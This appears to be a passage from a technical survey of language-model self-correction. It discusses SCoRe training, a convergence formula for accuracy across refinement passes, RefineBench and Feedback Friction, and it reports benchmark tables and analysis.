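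To test the effect of wording, they ran three sets of prompts at a temperature of 0. The first set came from Huang and colleagues. The second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided both words by asking whether the response was the most appropriate one. The table shows accuracy across all their benchmarks combined.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
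|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |

Prompt wording clearly caused much of the loss in accuracy. Temperature can't fully explain it, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy at temperature 0 in the 2023 experiments. The same comparison makes GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA look unusual. With the "find problems" prompt, a later version of the model at temperature 0 fell from 75.92 to 66.34, about a quarter of the original drop.

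The neutral prompt is better at preventing losses in accuracy than at producing gains. It added between 0.6 and 1.1 points with two extra calls, and on CommonSenseQA GPT-3.5 gained one correct answer in 1,221 questions. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, where the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, the review raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.35 to 75.92. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.92, with a single call.

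Neutral wording does not work everywhere either. Zhang compared five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, using the same first answers for each prompt. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt, which told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered it the least.

### Training a model to correct itself

Prompting does not change a model's judgement. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve that judgement with a method called SCoRe. Reinforcement learning makes good outputs more frequent by rewarding the model for them. SCoRe calculates the rewards from known answers during training, but the trained model has to revise without those answers.

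Simpler training did not work well. Kumar and colleagues first collected examples of successful corrections and trained models to imitate them. The resulting models either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to leave their first answers almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led to models that barely changed their first answers, because a model can earn the full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer.

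SCoRe discourages that shortcut in two stages. In the first, the training rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising better. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also receives a bonus:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. Changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a bonus of α, changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of α, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong gets neither.

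Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The percentages below are out of all 500 problems.

| Model | First answer | After one pass | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| With Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

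Before training, one correction pass lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Training also raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.4 points, more than the correction pass adds.

The gain was larger in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro improved its score from 52.4 to 64.6 in one pass without seeing any test results. But Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction, and they warn that further rounds may not be as effective.

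### Retests on newer models

Some newer language models can correct their own reasoning, so the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, that language models cannot yet do this, no longer holds in general. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models one self-correction pass at a temperature of 0, and most scores rose. The largest gains came on SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

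A SAT solution is hard to find but easy to check, and the models changed a correct solution to an incorrect one in at most 2.1% of all puzzles. But a short program could do the same check without error, so developers have little need for a model as evaluator on the task where self-refinement works best.

Refinement can still lower accuracy on problems where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from the reasoning benchmark BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it kept only 2.5 of its original 11 points and gained the rest on questions it had first answered wrong. When nearly nine in ten answers are wrong, even haphazard changes can raise the score, so such a gain is weak evidence that the model detected its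 errors.

Zhang's tests of 29 open-weight models also show that the effect of a single pass is hard to predict. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 trials on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations. On Corr2Cause, one pass raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 81.7% to 40.4%. A developer can't assume that one model's result will hold for another, even within the same family.

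In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reran the method from which Huang and colleagues had taken their GSM8K and CommonSenseQA prompts. Averaged over several newer models, it lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA by 3.67 points and raised it on GSM8K by 0.54, on about 100 questions each. Other correction methods did better. Self-Refine raised GSM8K accuracy from 86.46% to 91.74%, but a single prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning reached 91.96%.

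Tie and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length gained little from an added correction loop and took much longer. Such models may already do some checking before they answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) shows that models often recovered, within a single response, from errors that experimenters had planted in their reasoning.

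Models are still sensitive to doubts about their answers, but how sensitive now varies sharply between models. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two separate ways. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
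| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

After the mild question, GPT-5.2 corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 72 right ones to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held up under that question, but after the flat contradiction it changed 93 right answers to wrong ones. A review prompt that is safe for one model can therefore greatly lower another's accuracy, so a developer who changes models has to test the prompt again.

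Most of these retests stopped after one revision, including those by Zhang, Stav and colleagues, and Saadat and Nemzer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) followed three models for three rounds. DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and gained almost nothing after that, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model continued to improve and reached 68% and 61%. The proposed explanation is that weaker models make more calculation mistakes, which a second look can catch, while stronger models' remaining errors lie in how they set up the problem. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But correction rates count only repaired errors, so these results don't show how many right answers the extra rounds made wrong.

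## Predicting the accuracy curve from a single pass

If each pass fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones at constant rates, a developer can measure those rates once and predict the accuracy after every later pass. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this prediction and tests it on self-refinement loops of five passes.

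### From two rates to a curve

The formula uses two measures that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. The critique score, CS, is the repair rate R in Zhang's formula for net change. The confidence level, CL, is 1 − H, the chance that a right answer stays right after a pass.

After pass t, the right answers are those that were already right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

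Accₜ = CL · Accₜ₋₁ + CS · (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

Collecting the terms gives:

Accₜ = (CL − CS) · Accₜ₋₁ + CS

At some accuracy U, repairs and breakages cancel and a pass changes nothing. Putting U on both sides and solving for it gives the ceiling:

U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting the second equation from the same equation written for U shows what happens to the distance from the ceiling:

U − Accₜ = (CL − CS) · (U − Accₜ₋₁)

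Each pass therefore multiplies the gap by CL − CS, and after t passes:

Accₜ = U − (CL − CS)ᵗ · (U − Acc₀)

The factor lies between 0 and 1 as long as a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to be right after the next pass. A factor near 1 means the model keeps most of its answers, so accuracy changes slowly. A factor near 0 means the new answer hardly depends on the old one, so a single pass closes almost the whole gap.

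A pass raises average accuracy only if accuracy before the pass is below U. If accuracy starts above U, it falls towards U, so the "ceiling" is then a lower bound. With constant rates and a factor between 0 and 1, accuracy can't rise for two passes and then decline.

### Three loops that start at 60%

The table applies the formula to three invented loops, with accuracy in percent.

| Loop | CL | CS | Ceiling | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 |
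|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good check | 0.95 | 0.20 | 80 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 |
| Weak check | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Perfect check | 1.00 | 0.20 | 100 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 86.9 | 95.7 |

Out of 100 answers, the good check starts with 60 right and 40 wrong. Its first pass breaks 3 of the right answers and repairs 8 of the wrong ones, raising accuracy from 60% to 65%. At 80% accuracy, the same rates would break 4 answers and repair 4, so accuracy would stay at 80%.

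The weak check keeps nine in ten right answers, but its first pass makes 6 right answers wrong and corrects only 4 wrong ones. The same loop would help a model that started at 40% accuracy.

The perfect check repairs errors no faster than the good one, but it never breaks a right answer, whereas the good one breaks 5% of them per pass. That difference raises long-run accuracy by 20 points. Experiments with an oracle label create a perfect check artificially.

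Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same recurrence in *MarkovScale* and solve it for the number of passes needed to reach a target accuracy. With the good check, reaching 75% accuracy takes five passes, reaching 79% takes eleven, and 81% can't be reached with any number of passes.

### Rates measured on real models

The first four rows below use CL and CS from Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper, where the second prompt repeated the question. The last two rows use rates calculated from Stav and colleagues' counts of repaired and broken answers, in a loop where the model first wrote a critique. None of these loops had an outside check. The ceilings and gap factors follow from the formula, and all other figures are percentages.

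| Model and benchmark | Start | After one pass | CL | CS | Ceiling | Gap factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88.2 | 0.73 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84.4 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.9 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 14.5 | 96.0 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 96.5 | 25.0 | 87.8 | 0.72 |
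| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 13.5 | 22.7 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 0.10 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same ceiling on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 Turbo gains accuracy from a pass because it starts below that ceiling, while GPT-4 Turbo loses accuracy because it starts above it. Starting above the ceiling would also explain GPT-4's decline over two passes in the 2023 experiments.

Claude Haiku 4.5 comes within half a point of its ceiling in one pass, but the ceiling is only 13.8%.

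The review prompt changes the ceiling too. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors on GSM8K, CS rose from 44.9% to 47.9% but CL fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. This lowered the ceiling from 84.4% to 68.2%, below the model's starting accuracy of 71.0%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered CS, raised CL and left the ceiling at 83.5%. In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest ceiling.

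That choice needs a large test set, because small errors in CL cause large errors in the estimated ceiling. Suppose a developer tries the good check on 100 questions and sees it break 3 of the 60 right answers. By chance, that number could easily have been 1 or 6. With CS fixed at 0.20, the estimated ceiling would then be 92% or 67% instead of 80%. An error of that size would barely affect the forecast for the next pass but would make a forecast for the tenth nearly useless.

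### The five-round tests

Yang and colleagues measured the starting accuracy, CL and CS from one pass, drew the predicted curve and compared it with the measured accuracy over five passes. As before, the loop repeated the question and passed on only the latest answer. To reduce noise, they sampled five responses per question and averaged the results.

The tests used eight models, from open models with about 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets covering arithmetic, programming, instruction following, and questions about facts and common sense. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones, and accuracy approached the calculated ceiling without exceeding it.

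The formula necessarily reproduces the accuracy after pass 1, because CL and CS come from that pass, so only passes 2 to 5 test the forecast. Where accuracy barely changes over those passes, many other formulas would also fit. Yang and colleagues judged the fit by comparing plotted curves, so a developer can't tell from the comparison how many percentage points of error to expect.

In a stricter test, Yang and colleagues planted right and wrong first answers so that Llama3-8B began at 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% accuracy. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, as the formula predicts. A better first draft still helps in a short loop. With the good check, starting ten points higher leaves accuracy 4.2 points higher after three passes.

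Yang and colleagues ran only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets because of the cost. They tested GLM4-9B on all eight datasets, all eight models on BoolQ, and Llama3-8B on a range of tasks. They left further multi-step reasoning tasks and loops with real outside feedback to later work. Their simulation of a perfect check used known answers, so it does not show how a compiler or an incomplete test suite would behave.

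Wang and colleagues compared calculated ceilings with the accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached on five mathematics benchmarks. The average error was 2.88 points, and on three benchmarks it was at most 0.1. But they describe the rates used to calculate the ceilings as those observed after running the loop on the dataset. When a long run settles, repairs and breakages nearly balance over the whole run, so the calculated ceiling has to be close to the run's average accuracy, even if the rates changed along the way. The match is therefore weak evidence that one pass can predict the rest.

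### Where the assumptions fail

Yang and colleagues checked that CL and CS stay constant from round to round, but they show this only for Llama3-8B. Other experiments contradict this assumption. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek's gains nearly stopped after the first round, whereas a constant correction rate of 20% per round would have corrected 36% of the errors after two rounds and 49% after three, if no corrected answer became wrong again.

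The rate at which revision turns right answers wrong can also change. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that open-ended answers improved quickly at first and then drifted, with more right answers turning wrong as revisions accumulated. Multiple-choice answers stayed stable, but the models rarely corrected a wrong first choice. With such drift, accuracy can rise and then fall, which the formula does not allow.

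The derivation requires the next result to depend only on the current answer. Self-Refine breaks this condition because its optimizer reads the full history, which could raise or lower CS from one pass to the next.

Even without a history, labeling answers only "right" or "wrong" leaves out how hard each error is to repair. A slip in the last line of a solution is much easier to fix than a misreading of the question, but both count as wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong after self-correction repeated the original answer. If the model runs at temperature 0 and receives the same question and answer again, it should produce the same result, so its chance of correcting the error on the next pass is close to zero, whatever the average CS was on the first.

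Yang and colleagues first derive the formula for a single question, using only that question's own two rates. They then apply it to a whole dataset using average rates, which treats all questions as equally difficult. But the average correction rate covers only the questions that are still wrong, and each pass removes mostly easy ones from that group. The average therefore falls even if the model's chance of correcting each question stays the same.

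With the same perfect check and 40 wrong answers out of 100, 20 of the wrong answers might have a 35% chance of repair per pass and the other 20 a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, and accuracy after the first pass is still 68%. About 13 easy cases and 19 hard ones remain for the second pass.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, equal difficulty | 68.0 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 86.9 | 95.7 |
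| Accuracy, mixed difficulty | 68.0 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| Share of remaining errors repaired, mixed difficulty | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 6.0 |

A developer who measured only the first pass could not tell these loops apart and would overestimate accuracy after ten passes by about 8 points. If the hard cases had no chance of repair and the easy ones had a 40% chance, accuracy after the first pass would be the same, but its ceiling would be 80% instead of 100%.

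An imperfect check can hide part of this effect by repeatedly leading the model to change some right answers to wrong ones. The model can often solve those questions again, so they add easy cases to the group of wrong answers. This may be one reason Llama3-8B's rates looked steady.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, followed individual questions and found large differences between them. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check and rewrite its own solutions to 60 competition problems for up to 80 rounds. A majority vote over 128 independent attempts had failed on nine of the problems. A vote across 64 parallel runs of the loop solved five of those nine.

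On two of those five, accuracy rose quickly and settled at a high level. On two others it also settled quickly, but a large share of runs remained wrong. On the last, it was still climbing slowly after 80 rounds, which used about 10 million reasoning tokens. No single ceiling and gap factor could describe all five curves.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues argue that correct solutions eventually prevail if a pass is even slightly more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a correct one. When the difference is that small, the formula puts the accuracy ceiling just above 50%. That is enough for a majority vote over many long runs to find the correct answer, but a single run would still end on a wrong answer almost half the time.

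The same arithmetic applies to independent sampling when a perfect check keeps any right answer. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem, but the average across a benchmark can fall much more slowly if enough problems have a success rate near zero. That average then follows a power law, so each doubling of the attempts cuts it by about the same fraction.

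*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) and *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) report that code repair also improves early and then levels off. This pattern alone cannot confirm the formula, because it appears whether the tasks are equally hard or vary in difficulty.

### When the text stops changing

Prose often has no right answer to check against, but a program can still measure how much each pass changes the text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times. Each round was a single call with the paper's title and latest abstract as input, and there was no separate evaluator. They instructed the model to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving all technical content and avoiding unnecessary paraphrase.

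Wu and colleagues measured the change between two versions by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. They divided this count by the length of the longer version. At the default temperature, the average change Δ followed a simple curve closely, with t = 0 for the first revision:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The curve gives changes of about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four revisions. The part of the change above the 0.7% floor shrinks by about 60% with each revision. In a 1,500-character abstract, the floor is roughly ten characters, such as a hyphen or a replaced word.

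At temperature 0, the change fell from 5.9% in the first revision to 0.03% in the tenth. Every abstract came back unchanged at least once, on average after 2.6 rounds, but the final round still altered 8% of them. Results were similar for a smaller set of 15 abstracts from 2020.

The prompt probably explains some of this rapid settling, since it told the model to leave good sentences alone. The abstracts had also been through conference review, so they needed less repair than a rough draft would. Wu and colleagues propose using small edits as a signal to stop, but their curve measures only how much the model changes the text, not whether the text improves.

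They had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten of the abstracts. It chose the tenth revision every time and gave it 5 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness, scientific style and technical fidelity. Conciseness rose by 0.3 points in the first revision and by another 0.8 by the tenth, although most of the editing happened early. That mismatch, the tiny sample and the lack of human experts make this weak evidence that the later passes were worth running.

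A text stops changing when the model has no further edits to make, which depends on the model's preferences as well as on the text. Suppose an abstract reports an accuracy of 94% when the experiment gave 49%. Because the prompt requires the model to preserve every number and nothing in the abstract reveals the mistake, the wrong figure will remain after all ten rounds, though the sentence around it may become clearer.

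Even with an outside check, a draft that has stopped changing can still be wrong. In *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (2026), the feedback came from compiler errors, yet by round five about half of the repair rounds were resubmitting identical code that still did not compile.

In Yang and colleagues' terms, CL is 1 and CS is 0 when the answers no longer change. The formula for the ceiling then becomes 0/0, and accuracy can stay at any level indefinitely, including 0%.

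## RefineBench, 2025: finding the faults and fixing them

A refinement loop can stall because the evaluator misses a fault or because the optimizer cannot fix it. The accuracy curve looks much the same either way. *RefineBench* separates the two causes by running the same models on the same problems with and without a list of what each draft lacks.

### A thousand problems, each with a checklist

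RefineBench has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including mathematics (32%), humanities and social science (19%) and law (14%). They come from sources such as the California bar exam, South Korean university entrance essays and Humanity's Last Exam. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no items, ten on average and 23 at most. A few institutions supplied their own checklists, but for most problems, language models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers revised them by hand.

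In one bar exam problem, Steve agrees to sell Belle a lakeside plot with five 100-year-old oaks, then accepts a higher offer and plans to cut the trees down. The candidate has to discuss Belle's legal remedies. One of the 15 checklist items is whether the response explains that a court could reduce the price if the trees are gone by the time it enforces the sale.

The model under test writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 marks each item yes or no. In self-refinement, the next prompt is an instruction to keep improving the response unless there is absolutely nothing left to refine. The loop has no written critique step, so it is simpler than Self-Refine's. In guided refinement, the prompt lists the failed items, reworded from "Does the response…?" to "The response should…". Each run has a first draft and up to four refinement passes, for a maximum of five turns.

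### One problem, reread

One of the problems involves three empty boxes. Someone throws balls into them at random until no two boxes hold the same number, and the task is to find the expected number of throws. (It is 57/14, or about 4.1.)

In its first turn, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tried several approaches without feedback. It tracked the sorted counts, found that each new ball could change their order, and considered using the differences between boxes instead. By the third turn, it only checked whether its previous answer could be refined further, judged the solution complete and correct, and made no substantive change.

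That kind of check can catch a contradiction within a solution, but not a wrong assumption used throughout it. Across the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens in the second turn than in the first, and phrases that signal self-correction became much rarer.

### Full marks, pass by pass

The main score is the percentage of answers that satisfy every checklist item.

| Model | Feedback | Pass 0 | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
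|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed items | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | None | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 | Failed items | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Failed items | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
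| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Failed items | 8.1 | 57.6 | 77.7 | 86.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Failed items | 1.4 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 |

Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over four passes. RefineBench reports a loss of 0.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, though the rounded scores above give 0.2. On average, models signalled that they were finished around the third or fourth turn, although even the best had completed fewer than a third of its answers. Models that continued longer tended to score lower.

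Counting only perfect answers hides much of the decline in quality after rewriting. A draft that satisfies seven out of ten items scores zero, and it still scores zero if the rewrite fails two more. DeepSeek-R1's share of satisfied items fell 10.3 points, from 44.8% to 34.5%, but this drop barely shows in the table.

Nearly all of that loss came in pass 2. In pass 1, DeepSeek-R1 broke about 6% of the items it had satisfied and repaired about 3% of those it had failed. In pass 2, it broke 43% and repaired 14%. The formula for predicting later passes from the first gives a share of satisfied items of about 43% after pass 2, but the actual share was 33.7%.

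When the feedback listed the failed items, most of the improvement came in the first two passes. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 77% of its unfinished answers in pass 1, then 69%, 51% and 43% of those remaining in passes 2, 3 and 4. This decline is consistent with easier cases leaving the loop first. Stopping after two passes would have kept 95% of Claude's total gain, 90% of Gemini's and 84% of DeepSeek-R1's.

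GPT-5 finished below several weaker models in the guided setting, possibly because responses were limited to 10,000 tokens. Its first drafts earned full marks almost as often as Gemini's but satisfied only 53.4% of all items, compared with Gemini's 72.5%. This would happen if many of its responses were cut off or empty.

### What the checklist gives away

RefineBench concludes that some models can refine an answer but cannot identify what needs fixing. The checklists explain part of this gap. Belle's lawyer could write a sound answer without mentioning a price reduction, so the omission is a fault only because the graders wanted that point. An unaided model has to guess what the graders wanted, whereas a guided model is told and can add a paragraph.

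Some checklist items contain the solution. A biology problem lists eight groups, each pairing a type of mimicry or warning signal with two species and a trait, and asks in which three groups all the parts match. One checklist item requires the response to list only the correct groups, "(i.e., 1, 4, and 8)", so rewording that item as feedback gives the model the answer.

GPT-4.1, the evaluator, agreed with expert judgments 90% of the time in a human check. Its input includes the question, the response and the checklist but not the reference answer, so it may accept a mathematical solution with the right steps and a wrong result. In guided refinement, it both selects the feedback and marks the rewrite. Claude's 98.4% is therefore based on GPT-4.1's marking, and human graders might give a lower score.

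A further test gave two models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed.

| Model | Feedback | Pass 0 | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Whole checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Failed items | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
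| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed items | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |

With the checklist alone, Llama had closed 67% of the gap between unaided and guided refinement by pass 4, and Gemini had closed 70%. Most of the gap therefore came from the models not knowing the requirements. A longer first prompt could have stated them, as Huang and colleagues argued about Self-Refine. The benchmark includes no first drafts written with the checklist, so it does not show how much of the jump at pass 1 required a second attempt.

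The verdicts on individual items matter more in later passes. Llama did slightly better in pass 1 when given the whole checklist than when given only the items it had failed, but with the whole checklist it then levelled off. With fresh verdicts after each rewrite, it gained another 26.5 points. A developer who can provide only a list of requirements can expect most of the benefit from one pass. Two or three passes are worthwhile if an evaluator can reliably check each requirement.

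When the prompt included only half of the checklist, models fixed the included items but struggled with the omitted ones. A loop can therefore look successful on its own checklist while the output still fails requirements that the checklist leaves out.

### Law, contest mathematics and small models

Law was the main exception to the flat scores in unaided refinement. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to +2.5. Law problems have the longest checklists, at 13.4 items on average, and reward answers that raise many separate issues. A model can therefore earn marks on a second pass by adding an issue, even if it finds no mistake. This explanation is only a guess, and it does not account for GPT-5, which refined poorly in law but well in mathematics and statistics.

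Claude Sonnet 4 improved without feedback on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. *ThinkTwice* (2026) reports that a frontier model scored slightly lower on the same competition after a self-refinement prompt. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points in a single run, so a small gain or loss is weak evidence.

Small models often cannot use feedback even when it is explicit. Llama-3.1-8B reached 30.1% in guided refinement, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 1.8%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure with a tool that checked whether cited web links worked. GPT-5.1 finished in two or three rounds on 87.3% of questions. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links persisted across up to 14 rounds.

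### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested whether stronger models can use good feedback that does not reveal the answer. A solver attempted each problem, and a program compared its result with the known answer. If the result was wrong, a feedback model explained the error and the solver tried again, for up to ten iterations. The feedback model saw the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where available, a worked solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its comments.

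Accuracy could not fall, as in the earlier experiments with an oracle label. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was run with and without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering). GPT-4.1 mini wrote the strongest form of feedback. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, and multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and base 16.

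Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four iterations and then slowed sharply. Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it used all the valid feedback. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25% below the target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on the science questions of GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at five-digit decimal multiplication, but no solver exceeded 20% accuracy on the same task in base 16.

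Llama-4-Maverick did better with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Its score was 26.7 points higher on AIME, at 73.3%, and 10.6 points higher on GPQA, at 96.5%. Without explanations, it still had about 14% of GPQA questions wrong at the end, even though each question has four options and eliminating the wrong ones would solve it within four attempts. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often returned to one or two wrong options on multiple-choice tests.

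To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had o4-mini classify the problems Claude left unsolved. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver did not use clear and accurate feedback. The share varied by task and version of Claude. In a sample, human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications.

The label covers both ignoring advice and being unable to act on it, and some of the advice was poor. In one published example of resistance, Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback told it to review the historical timeline but gave no new facts, and Scout chose wheat again. Many histories of that revolution begin with Borlaug's wheat, so the repeated answer was at least defensible.

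### Explanations that failed

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes of the plateau:

- **Confidence.** The probability a model assigned to its first answer did not consistently predict how much it would improve.
- **Familiarity.** Wikipedia page views, used as a rough measure of how often a subject appeared in training data, showed no consistent relationship with accuracy on factual questions.
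- **Complexity.** Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it started lower on the harder task.
- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. All three failed on 5 of the 14 AIME problems that defeated at least one of them, but on only 2 of 29 such GPQA questions.

The researchers also tried to keep solvers from repeating answers. Raising the temperature with each iteration made outputs more varied but barely improved accuracy. Generating 25 answers at each step and discarding those already tried improved results, but they still fell short of the target. This method also uses far more compute per pass.

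### Why one study reaches full marks and the other doesn't

The two studies tested different kinds of repair. A RefineBench item often states what the answer should contain, so the model can satisfy it by adding a point or an explanation. In *Feedback Friction*, the feedback points out an error without giving the correct result, so the model still has to solve the problem. Its stricter marking adds to the difference, because an exact-answer test gives no credit for a response that follows the feedback but still gets the answer wrong.

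The ability to find faults therefore limits a loop when the requirements are hidden but easy to meet. Once the faults are identified, the model's ability to correct them is the limit. A developer can tell which limit applies by giving the optimizer a few correct, human-written criticisms. If the drafts get better, the evaluator needs improving; otherwise, more criticism from the same evaluator is unlikely to help.

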